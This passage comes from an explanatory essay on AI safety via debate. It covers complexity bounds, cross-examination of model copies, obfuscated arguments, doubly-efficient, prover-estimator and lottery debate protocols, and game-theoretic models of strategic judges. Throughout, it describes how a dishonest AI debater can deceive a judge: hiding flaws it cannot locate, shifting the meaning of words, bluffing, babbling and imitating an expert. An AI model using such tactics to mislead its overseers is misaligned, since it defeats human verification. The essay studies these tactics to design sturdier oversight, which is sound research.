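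For example, there are 172 primes below 1,024, but Alice claims 173. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, and Alice splits it again. As with the exclusive-or of 1,024 features, ten splits narrow the disagreement to a single point, in this case one number. The judge only has to check Alice's sums and test whether that number is prime. If Alice's count is right, she can defend whichever half Bob disputes. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes *n* splits.

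The same method works for any long computation that uses little memory. Alice states what the memory holds halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they continue until they disagree about one step. Debate with a silent judge can therefore settle every problem in PSPACE, but no others. A computer can find out who wins with perfect play by working through every possible debate one at a time, remembering only the current transcript and the best result so far at each turn. This takes a very long time but little memory, so any problem that such a debate settles is in PSPACE.

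### Random questions that everyone sees

Letting the judge ask random questions in public barely changes this calculation. At the judge's turns, the computer keeps a running average instead of the best result so far. It still needs only polynomial memory, as long as it can also calculate the question policy's probabilities in polynomial memory. Random public questions therefore don't increase the range of problems that debate can settle.

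This is consistent with the benefits of questions in feature debate, where the judge could hear only a fixed number of arguments and questions made up for the missing rounds. PSPACE is the limit for debates of any polynomial length, where the debaters can already have those extra rounds.

In theory, however, one untrusted adviser facing random public questions can prove as much to a judge as two debaters can. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys several games in which one player argues for yes and the other side's moves are coin tosses. These games also settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, even if the judge must accept true claims at least two-thirds of the time and false ones at most one-third.

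The judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript either. Feigenbaum describes debates in which the judge tosses a few coins, reads a fixed number of bits of the transcript however long the debate is, and still picks the right winner with high probability. This works because the players write their moves in a code that makes errors easy to find. These debates can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

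These methods require a judge whose procedure the players can write out as a mathematical formula, but with human judgement the players can only get answers to particular questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about single advisers and random spot checks fail when the computation can consult such a "black box". They therefore bring back the second debater, because an opponent who knows where the error is can point to it without anyone having to encode human judgement as a formula.

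### Questions that only one debater sees

A refereed game has two opposed provers and a referee who may send each of them questions. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, describe the version with private questions, in which each prover sees only their own exchanges with the referee. One prover argues for yes and the other for no, and the one with the right answer must be able to win with high probability whatever the other does.

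A small example shows why privacy matters. Bob claims that the judge can get to Bali with one change of planes. He is wrong, because flights from home go only to Singapore and flights to Bali leave only from Jakarta. The judge has time to look up only one flight, and Alice chooses which. If Bob hears her choice before naming the stopover, he says Singapore when she picks the first flight and Jakarta when she picks the second. Either way, the judge finds that the flight exists, and Bob wins.

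Now the judge separately and privately asks Alice which flight to check and Bob where to change planes, so Bob can't choose a stopover to suit her answer. If Alice picks the flight by tossing a coin, Bob loses at least half the time when his claim is false, and never loses when he truthfully names a real route. The chance that the false claim survives the checks in ten separate debates is at most 1 in 1,024.

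The judge could avoid secrecy here by making Bob name the stopover before Alice chooses. This fails when the full answer is too long to state. In the halving method, Alice can write down the state of the memory halfway through because the memory is small. But a computation in EXP may use an exponentially large memory, and she could reveal only a few pieces of it. If she knows which pieces matter to her opponent's case, she can choose their contents to suit her own case.

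Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that polynomially many private questions are enough to settle every problem in EXP. Their proof uses arithmetization, which turns statements about a computation into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so an error in one place shows up almost everywhere, and a referee can detect it by asking about random points.

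EXP is also the upper bound, because Koller and Megiddo had shown how to solve a zero-sum game with hidden moves in time polynomial in the size of its game tree. A debate of polynomial length has an exponentially large tree, so the calculation takes exponential time. It is no longer enough to work through one transcript at a time, because a debater has to choose the same move at every point in an information set, so the best move at one point depends on what might be happening at the others. Nobody has proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE, but most complexity theorists believe it is.

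The judge needs follow-up questions to gain this extra power. With a single round, in which the judge sends each debater one message, hears both replies and decides, a judge who asks questions privately can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. A debater's strategy is then an exponentially long list of replies to possible questions, but Feige and Kilian found a way to calculate nearly optimal lists using only polynomial memory. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, reaches the same limit with a method that repeatedly adjusts both sides' strategies. He notes that the method seems to work only for one round, because it is unclear how to keep the calculation accurate over more. He leaves open which problems the judge can settle with any other fixed number of rounds.

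Even a single round of private questions is enough to cover PSPACE, whereas a silent judge needs the number of rounds to grow with the size of the problem.

### Cross-examination

Debaters in a refereed game remember everything the judge has asked them, so a dishonest one can keep adjusting a false story to fit its earlier replies. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, which takes this ability away. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, and copies can't communicate with each other. The judge doesn't follow these exchanges, but a debater can quote them as evidence.

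Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters in experiments with people often avoided being caught by using ambiguous words. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each half looks right because she has changed what "between" means.

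Bob can instead ask a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers yes, Alice has counted 5 twice, and he attacks her addition. If the copy answers no, only 7 is left, and he attacks her second claim. If copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

In this example, Bob could have asked Alice what she meant. Cross-examination becomes essential when clearing up every ambiguity would take more text than the judge can read. The copies then preserve Alice's position so that she can't change it later, and Bob can show the judge any part of it without making the judge read the rest.

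This requires debaters that someone can copy and isolate, which is easy with an AI system and impossible with a person. Bob also has to know roughly how Alice's copies will reply, or he won't know what to ask. Barnes and Christiano therefore assume that the debaters are copies of the same system and that each knows everything the other knows. A copy might deliberately give answers too vague to use. Barnes and Christiano also suspect that the game might have no equilibrium, since each debater wants to be predictable to its own copies but not to its opponent. The debate would then count as truth-promoting under Kovařík and Carey's definition only because there would be no equilibrium that could lead to a wrong answer.

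### How much cross-examination adds

A map puzzle shows what isolated copies make possible. Three countries all border one another, and Bob falsely claims that two colours are enough to give neighbours different colours. But if the judge asks him for the colours of any two countries, he can always name two different ones.

Suppose the judge instead questions two isolated copies of Bob. The judge asks one copy for the colour of a country, and asks the other about either the same country or the next one clockwise. The copies should name the same colour for the same country and different colours for neighbours. If Bob's claim is false, the copies must fail on at least one of the six possible pairs of questions, whatever they plan in advance. A judge who picks a pair at random therefore catches a false claim at least one time in six.

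On a ring of 101 countries, which also needs three colours, the chance can fall to 1 in 202. An opponent who knew how the copies would reply could tell the judge which pair to ask about and expose them every time. This is how an opponent can find one flaw in an exponentially long answer. Colouring exponentially large maps with three colours is a typical problem in NEXP.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeat the usual claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to all of NEXP. This is correct as a lower bound. Gutoski notes that a judge who separately questions two provers on the same side can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. A judge with access to isolated copies of a debater could do the same while ignoring the opponent.

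NEXP probably isn't the exact limit when both sides can be cross-examined. Gutoski's closest equivalent is a game between two teams whose members can't communicate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor proved that such games can settle every problem in EXP^NP, a class that contains NEXP and also the problems in which a "no", rather than a "yes", has an exponentially long proof. Gutoski's best upper limit is higher than EXP^NP, so the exact class is unknown.

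Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, give NEXP as an upper bound for team games with a bounded number of moves. This bound fits a simpler case, in which one team of isolated players tries to guarantee a win against a single opponent. If the team can do so, the proof is its complete strategy, which a computer can check against everything the opponent might do.

The minimum also depends on how the judge finds the flaw. *Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, in which Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the NEXP result, reports an earlier finding that when computations can consult certain black boxes, separated provers can't even settle every problem in coNP, a class inside PSPACE. If human judgement is the black box, a judge who questions copies at random may learn much less than the NEXP result suggests. An opponent who can predict the copies avoids this problem by naming the question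 to ask, as in the example of the ring of 101 countries. So the claim about cross-examination relies on the debaters knowing each other very well.

### Flaws that nobody can find

All of these results assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Bob could refute Alice's count of primes because he knew the right number for every half. With real AI systems, both debaters may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

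*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates obfuscation with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims the number is prime. A standard test quickly shows she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he picks a wrong interval, Alice wins. If he picks the right one, she divides it again and he has to guess again.

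The problem also arose unplanned in earlier experiments. It is worse than having a judge who doesn't know what to ask, because the honest debater doesn't know either. Three newer protocols try to address it. In each, fixed rules determine how the debate reaches the one small question a human answers.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) deals with the problem by making Alice write out her complete reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads it and points to a wrong step, and the human judges only that step. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts a contract that would take experts far too long to read closely. With debate, the experts only have to check a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

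In this protocol, Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob, because he can check every step by predicting what a human would say about it. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, which is only a little more. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove versions for human judgements that are always the same and for ones that vary at random, as when different people answer the same question differently.

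The main assumption is that the complete reasoning exists in a form that people could check given enough time. Writing it all out also takes a lot of work. A programmer would have to document in advance why every piece of the software works, whereas a reviewer in an ordinary debate would ask only about the suspicious parts.

### Estimating where the flaw is

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, keeps the shorter kind of argument but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim down the same way, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

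The payoffs reward Alice for correctly predicting Bob's errors. Suppose Bob gives the last claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice says this is too high. If the human finds the claim false, Alice gets 0.9. If the human finds it true, she loses 0.1. When claims like this are true 90% of the time, she breaks even on average. She profits only if she knows something that Bob's estimate leaves out. In earlier rounds, the payoffs work the same way, except that a random draw from Bob's probabilities replaces the human's verdict.

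Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 0.1 too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

The human needs evidence to judge the last claim, and the protocol gets it from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen any of the debate. As in cross-examination, the copy can't tailor its reply to the disputed claim.

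The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can secure a certain positive average payoff against any Bob, if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *x*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ*x*. The protocol also guarantees that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, some Bob can keep her average payoff low with only somewhat more computing power than she has. An honest Alice with only unstable arguments may lose, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest one.

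The conditions for these guarantees can be hard to meet in practice. Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels. Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is then 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, while up to 1 is at stake in the last round. The theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if two conditions each fail on at most about 4 questions in 100,000. She must be able to answer the smaller claims, and her argument must be stable. Bob's computation also grows by a factor of eight with each claim added to a level. The July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

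### Drawing the next claim by lot

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues replace Bob's estimates with a random check. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he has no idea which ones are false.

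If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once if he is right.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to stability in the prover-estimator protocol and is also written ρ. It measures roughly how thinly Alice could spread the mistakes that overturn her conclusion. Each of her claims gets a weight, so that every set of mistakes that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob then draws a claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim if the conclusion is false.

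For the 66 papers, each claim has a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion instead requires all 66 claims to be true, each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 66. The protocol therefore suits arguments from many independent pieces of evidence better than long proofs in which every step matters.

Alice must then defend the claim that Bob has drawn by breaking it down further, and the human judges only the last claim. With *d* levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least

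$$\rho^{-d}$$

For ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times raises it above 99% and requires 300 human judgements. If each claim had 99 smaller claims, checking every claim at the bottom level would require about 970,000 judgements. An honest Alice wins every time if she can find an argument with low enough sensitivity and correctly answer all the claims in it.

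Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for such arguments if human judgement is a black box. Anyone who checks the argument needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ. Doubly-efficient debate needs far fewer judgements from the human, but this doesn't contradict the result. The bound also includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, and he has to go through the whole written argument.

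### Honesty against any opponent

Li, Xun and colleagues present the stronger guarantee as their main improvement over the prover-estimator protocol. They describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice wins against any Bob. If Alice's answer is wrong, a Bob who follows the lottery almost certainly wins after enough repetitions, whatever she tries.

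The prover-estimator protocol guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice, the leader, chooses a strategy first and Bob, the follower, sees it and chooses his best response. Whenever Alice's strategy is dishonest, Bob has a response that keeps her average payoff low, but that response may depend on her strategy. The proof constructs it by repeatedly playing Alice against herself to learn which errors she can detect.

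Rock-paper-scissors shows how large the gap between these guarantees can be. The follower can beat any move the leader shows, but no single move wins against everything. Alice keeps changing during training, so a Bob who has learned to beat an earlier version of her may lose to the current one. A Bob who follows the lottery doesn't need to relearn anything when she changes. Li, Xun and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice, but they report no training experiments of their own.

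"Dominant" is a slight exaggeration, because the theorem shows that the lottery works well against any strategy Alice uses, but not that it is always Bob's best reply. If Bob knew that Alice always lied about the same paper, he would do better to pick that paper than to draw one at random. With enough repetitions the difference hardly matters, because Bob already wins almost every time with the lottery.

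The lottery's guarantee also covers every individual question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions.

### Formal questioners and puzzled people

In all three protocols, the human judge asks no questions and only answers one small question at the end. The opponent chooses that question in doubly-efficient debate, Alice chooses it in prover-estimator debate, and a lottery determines it in Li, Xun and colleagues' protocol.

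The lottery nevertheless comes close to a judge who is a chance player. An honest Bob makes no real choices, because he draws the next claim at random with probabilities fixed by Alice's claims. The judge could draw it instead and ask Alice to justify it. The judge would then be a chance player questioning a single debater. The proof would still work, since it uses only the rule Bob follows.

Alice can exploit a judge who asks about whatever seems puzzling instead of choosing questions by lottery. Suppose the judge asks only about the 20 papers on Alice's list that look most doubtful. Alice can put all 17 false claims among the other 46, and the judge will never find one. The lottery protects against this because every set of mistakes that matters has a fair chance of coming up, including mistakes in claims that look too dull to question.

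The judge can still ask about things that seem puzzling. A judge who does this half the time and uses the lottery the other half has at least a one in eight chance of picking a false claim, compared with one in four for the lottery alone. Over three levels, this judge needs about eight times as many debates for the same guarantee if the puzzling questions are useless, and fewer if they are good.

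Private questions are easier for people to adopt. A judge can talk to two AI debaters in separate conversations, as an investigator does with witnesses. The EXP result doesn't carry over, because Feige and Kilian's proof relies on questions about the values of polynomials at random points, and the judge's questions wouldn't be like that. But a debater who hasn't heard the other conversation still has to guess which part of its story the judge is about to check.

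## A judge with goals of their own

A judge who picks questions at random keeps asking even when the reply is certain to be useless, while a strategic judge asks only when the reply might help enough to justify the question. Suppose the strategic judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and loses *c* for each question. Whether a question is worth losing *c* depends on how often the debaters lie, and whether a debater gains by lying depends on how often the judge asks.

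### Three players

If the judge's strategy is fixed, the debaters still play a two-player zero-sum game. But a strategic judge's best strategy depends on what the debaters do, so each of the three strategies has to be a best response to the other two.

The judge also needs beliefs. When Bob claims something that the judge can't see, the judge has to decide how likely it is to be true, which depends on when Bob would make such a claim. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions:

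- At every information set, each player's strategy is the best response to the other strategies, given that player's beliefs.
- Wherever play can lead under these strategies, the beliefs follow from them by Bayes' rule.

In the holiday debate, suppose the two-week passport service exists with probability ½, and Bali is the right answer if it does. Alice always says Alaska. Bob can agree with her, which is a draw, or argue for Bali by claiming that the service exists. The judge can then rule at once or ask for a source, which Bob has only if his claim is true. Asking reduces the judge's payoff by 0.1.

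If Bob never bluffed, the judge wouldn't ask, and Bob could bluff safely. If he always bluffed, the judge would always ask, and he would do better to agree with Alice. So both have to randomise. When the service doesn't exist, Bob gains 1 from a bluff if the judge doesn't ask and loses 1 if the judge does, so he is indifferent between bluffing and agreeing with Alice only if the judge asks half the time. The judge is indifferent about asking only if 10% of Bob's claims are false, because the expected benefit of asking then equals its cost. Bob must therefore bluff in one-ninth of the cases where the service doesn't exist. The judge then accepts a false claim in one debate out of 36.

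The judge would not ask more often if questions took less from their payoff. If a question took only 0.01, Bob would bluff in just 1 case out of 99, and the judge would still ask half the time, because Bob's payoffs determine that frequency. A judge who could commit to asking slightly more than half the time would deter every bluff. Without that commitment, a judge who expects no bluffs has no reason to ask a question that lowers their payoff.

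The same game has a much worse equilibrium. Suppose Bob never argues for Bali, even when the service exists, because the judge would treat the claim as a bluff and rule against him without asking. Alaska therefore always wins, even though it is the wrong answer half the time. Since Bob never makes the claim, Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what the judge would believe if he did. The belief that he is bluffing looks unreasonable, since Bob has more reason to make the claim when he can prove it, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it. A debate with even one such equilibrium is not truth-promoting.

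### Talk that costs nothing

Asking for a source works because Bob can't produce one for a service that doesn't exist. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that a speaker can send without expense or penalty, whether or not they are true. Crawford and Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982, in which an informed speaker addresses a listener whose interests partly differ from the speaker's.

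Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speakers' messages have nothing to do with the truth and the judge rightly ignores them. The speakers then have no reason to send anything more informative. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true before the debate, the judge accepts it and is right 70% of the time. Letting the judge ask questions doesn't remove this equilibrium, because the replies are also cheap talk. If asking takes any effort, the judge won't ask.

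Babbling is the basis of a pessimistic result in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, which Yongqiang Chen and colleagues first posted in October 2025. In their model of competitive debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Each wants to maximise the probability that the judge picks its side. The judge starts with some information *X*₀, which consists of each debater's initial answer and reasoning, and then reads the debate. Proposition 2.4 states that

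$$\min_J \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}(J)} P(\text{wrong verdict}) = R(X_0)$$

Here *J* is the judge's strategy and ℰ(*J*) is the set of equilibria between the debaters once they know that strategy. *R*(*X*₀) is the lowest error rate the judge could achieve from the initial information alone. The judge chooses the best strategy, but the debaters then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge.

The proof has two halves. The judge can always ignore the debate, so the error rate need not exceed *R*(*X*₀). But whatever strategy the judge chooses, the debaters have an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the answer, so the judge can't guarantee a lower error rate.

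### How far the result reaches

Chen and colleagues describe the proposition as a worst case, and consider it compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped judges. For debaters who both know the answer, however, a stronger conclusion follows from their assumptions. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. Alice has to argue that it is true and Bob that it is false. They can send the same messages in either case, and the judge reacts to those messages in the same way. The debaters therefore face exactly the same zero-sum game whether the claim is true or false. A zero-sum game has only one value, so Alice wins with the same probability *v* in both cases. The judge is right with probability

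$$0.7v + 0.3(1-v) = 0.3 + 0.4v$$

This is at most 0.7 in every equilibrium. Asking questions doesn't help, even in private, if the judge can't check the replies. In the Bali flights example, private questions worked because the judge could look up one flight.

The choice of equilibrium matters when each debater knows something the other doesn't. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private. Alice argues that the coins differ and Bob that they match, and the judge rules for Alice if they report different faces. Neither can gain by lying, because the other's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium in which the judge is always right. Random reports are also an equilibrium, in which the judge is right half the time, and Proposition 2.4 counts only this one.

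Whether debaters are assigned sides also matters. Debaters who choose their own answers can both give the true one, but in cheap talk nothing prevents them from both giving the same false one.

Chen and colleagues then rank competitive debate below a collaborative kind, in which each debater's payoff is the amount of information it gives the judge about the right answer. This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. Rewarding debaters for information about the right answer would require knowing that answer, so in their experiments Chen and colleagues prompt the debaters to collaborate instead.

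Those experiments asked language models to find errors in GPT-4's responses. The score had a maximum of 100 and penalised missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini scored 81 on its own and 62 when it judged a competitive debate between itself and Llama 3.1 70B. The proposition can't explain this drop, because a judge who reasons correctly never does worse by hearing a debate. The drop must come from the judge's mistakes. Consistent with this, swapping the judge changed the competitive debate score by nearly 23 points but left the collaborative score almost unchanged.

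Babbling remains possible even when speakers can publicly waste money to back up what they say, because a judge can ignore the wasted money as easily as the words. Kartik (2005) studies this setting in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. Wasting money can create equilibria that cheap talk alone doesn't have, so theorists look for principled ways to rule some out, usually by restricting what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. Kartik finds that the standard restrictions achieve little here and that a stricter one is quite useful.

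A judge who knows something about the topic is in a better position if the debaters don't know exactly what the judge knows. A false claim is more likely than a true one to contradict that knowledge, so debaters no longer face the same game when arguing for a false claim as when arguing for a true one.

### An expert, a quack and a judge

Hörner and Onuchic build a model around this advantage in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, such as the percentage by which a country's population grew or shrank last year, and every value is equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the number, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be the expert.

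The two speakers each name a number at the same time. The judge also receives a private signal, which is the true number plus an error drawn uniformly from −ε̄ to ε̄. The judge must then choose one speaker and gets 1 if that speaker is the expert. A speaker gets 1 if chosen. If the speakers are chatbots, the expert is the one with access to the relevant documents.

In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. The judge considers a number plausible if it lies within ε̄ of the private signal. The expert's number is always plausible, so if the quack's isn't, the judge knows who the expert is. If both numbers are plausible, they are equally likely to be true, and the judge tends to choose the speaker with the more extreme number.

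This preference is what stops the quack from playing safe. Suppose ε̄ is ½. A quack who says 0 is plausible half the time, while one who says 1 is plausible only a quarter of the time. If the judge broke ties with a coin toss, the quack would prefer numbers close to 0. Favouring extreme numbers makes up the difference exactly:

| Quack's number | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of winning if ties go to a coin toss | Chance of winning if ties favour extreme numbers |
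|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 20.8% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 12.5% | 20.8% |

The quack is now willing to choose at random because, for someone who knows nothing, every number is equally good on average. The judge is willing to favour extreme numbers in a tie because either choice is equally good. The expert has no reason to lie because only the true number is certain to be plausible.

With ε̄ = ½, the judge identifies the expert for certain in 58% of cases and guesses in the other 42%, so the judge chooses correctly 79% of the time overall. A judge who cares about the number rather than the speaker can also get it exactly right 79% of the time, and no other equilibrium improves on this.

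The game also has worse equilibria. In one, the speakers babble and the judge is right half the time. In another, the expert says only whether the number is positive or negative, the quack picks one of these at random, and the judge chooses correctly about 69% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic's main theorem is therefore about the best equilibrium, whereas Chen and colleagues' proposition is about the worst one.

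### Why a longer debate doesn't help

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the judge couldn't do better than in this equilibrium, even by committing in advance to any rule for choosing a speaker. Once the expert tells the truth, the judge is right exactly when the quack loses. The judge and the quack are therefore playing a zero-sum game, in which announcing a strategy first brings no advantage.

The proof also covers every longer form of debate, including one in which the judge asks questions. Before the debate starts, the quack can pick a number at random and then answer every question as the expert would if that number were true. If both speakers' numbers are compatible with the judge's signal, their answers look equally genuine no matter how many questions the judge asks. With ε̄ = ½, this happens in 42% of debates, and the judge can only guess. The quack therefore wins at least 21% of the time,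 the same as when both speakers name one number and stop. If asking questions takes any time or effort, the judge is better off not asking.

A longer exchange can even leave the judge worse off. If the second speaker hears the first before reporting, and ε̄ is below ¼, every truth-telling equilibrium gives the judge a lower payoff than simultaneous reports do. A quack who speaks second can take the expert's answer into account when making up their own.

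### What would make questions worth asking

Questions are useless in this model partly because the expert's opening answer contains everything the expert knows. If there were instead two independent numbers, the speakers had room for only one in their opening statements, and the judge had a signal about each, a question about the second number would give the judge another chance to catch the quack. With ε̄ = ½, a quack who guesses both numbers at random is plausible on both only 17% of the time, so the judge's error rate would fall from 21% to about 9%. (A quack who avoids pairs of extreme numbers can do a little better.) The question would be worth asking if it reduced the judge's payoff by less than about 0.12. It would have no value if the judge knew nothing about the second number.

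The quack also knows exactly how a real expert would answer. In practice, someone who doesn't know the subject may not know which details belong together. A pretend historian of Rome might give a plausible date for a battle but name the wrong general. Follow-up questions could expose such mistakes if the judge knows how the answers should be related, even without knowing the right answer to any single question.

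Hörner and Onuchic suggest letting the speakers question each other, because an expert may know what the other speaker doesn't. In their model this would not help, since the quack lacks only one number and everyone can see how to fake it. Their proof that the expert tells the truth also requires the expert to know everything the quack knows, so it fails if each has information the other lacks.

They mention one more exception, a judge who can commit to a rule for choosing neither speaker. Because both speakers know who the expert is, such a judge could get them to reveal it. For instance, the judge could ask both to name the expert and choose nobody if they disagree. The quack then loses whatever he says, so he has no reason to lie.

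### Evidence that a judge can check

When speakers have evidence they can't fake, a judge has to worry about what they leave out. Rappoport (2025) notes that in trials, audits and investment pitches, the main danger is often omission rather than misrepresentation, and a rational observer is sceptical of whatever an interested party presents. Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor who looks for jurors with the least sceptical beliefs about what evidence is available.

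Scepticism can be so effective that the judge doesn't need to ask anything. Suppose Bob recommends a hotel in Bali that has one to five stars, with each rating equally likely. He has a certificate of the rating, which he can show or withhold but can't forge, and he wants the judge to think the hotel is as good as possible.

If the judge took silence to mean three stars, the average, Bob would show a certificate for four or five stars. Silence would then mean one to three stars, with an average of two, so he would also show a certificate for three. That would leave one or two stars, with an average of 1.5, so he would show a certificate for two as well. Bob therefore stays silent only about a one-star hotel, and the judge can infer the rating from his silence.

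Economists call this the unravelling argument. Milgrom made it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Grossman published a version in the same year. The judge in feature debate drew no conclusions from what debaters left out, and was helped by asking questions. A strategic judge does draw such conclusions, and so could do without the questions. But this works only if the judge knows what Bob wants and that he has the certificate.

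Suppose there is only a 50% chance that he has one. He now hides ratings of one and two stars among the cases in which he has nothing to show. The judge's estimate after silence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 2.6$$

Bob therefore makes a two-star hotel look better by keeping quiet and a three-star hotel look better by showing the certificate. Asking Bob whether he has a certificate is useless, because he can say no and the judge can't prove otherwise.

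Alice can solve this problem if she wants the hotel to look bad and has the certificate whenever Bob does. Bob shows ratings of four and five, and Alice shows ratings of one and two. If neither shows anything, either the hotel has three stars or there is no certificate. Three stars is the right estimate in both cases, so even a naive judge, who takes silence to mean three stars, makes the right estimate.

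*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition has this effect. If the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, a single interested party may be enough. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, adding rivals doesn't generally solve the problem. For example, if Alice also earned a commission on trips to Bali, both would hide the low ratings. But sufficiently opposed interests can make up for the judge's lack of sophistication.

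AI debate is designed to give the debaters opposed interests, so it is a favourable case for this result. Alice and Bob also had room to present all the relevant evidence, which was a single certificate in this example. In feature debate, an honest debater may not have enough room, and the judge then needs to ask questions or be more sceptical about what is missing.

Opposed interests can also disappear when there are more than two debaters. Sornwanee gives his naive judge a payoff of 1 for the right answer, but this doesn't make the judge any less naive. Suppose the evidence for the true answer is slightly stronger and the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Any even number of debaters will all give the true answer, as two do, because stronger evidence breaks a tie. An odd number will all give the false answer, because two answers can't tie and the side with more debaters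 wins. If the false answer has the stronger evidence and the debaters would slightly prefer the judge to be right, an even number will all give the false answer and an odd number the true one.

### The burden of proof

When neither debater is certain to have evidence, a judge still has to decide how to interpret silence. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify the documents the two sides submit, but not how much each side knows. The unravelling argument therefore fails, because a party that submits nothing may have nothing to submit. Shin nevertheless finds a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator follows a simple decision rule.

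The hotel example shows why the burden of proof may fall more heavily on one side. Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be good or bad. Bob can prove its quality with probability 0.9 and Alice can with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Bob would show that it is good and Alice would show that it is bad. If the hotel is good, there is a 10% chance that nobody shows anything. If it is bad, the chance is 50%. After hearing nothing, the judge should therefore put the probability that the hotel is good at

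$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}$$

If neither debater offers proof, the judge rules against Bob, because Bob is better informed and so was more likely to have proof if he was right. If Alice were better informed, the lack of proof would count in Bob's favour.

Suppose the judge can also look up the rating at a cost. This is worth doing only when both debaters are silent, which happens in 30% of debates, and only if it costs less than 1/6, the chance that the verdict would otherwise be wrong. If Bob were certain to have proof whenever the hotel was good, his silence would show that it was bad, and the judge would never need to look up the rating.

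## A judge who commits to a rule for asking

A judge who asks only when a question looks worthwhile will stop asking once the debaters stop lying, and then lying becomes advantageous again. A judge can prevent this cycle by fixing the question policy in advance and keeping to it. To the debaters, such a judge is again a chance player, but the judge has chosen the probabilities for their effect on what the debaters say.

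### What a promise to ask is worth

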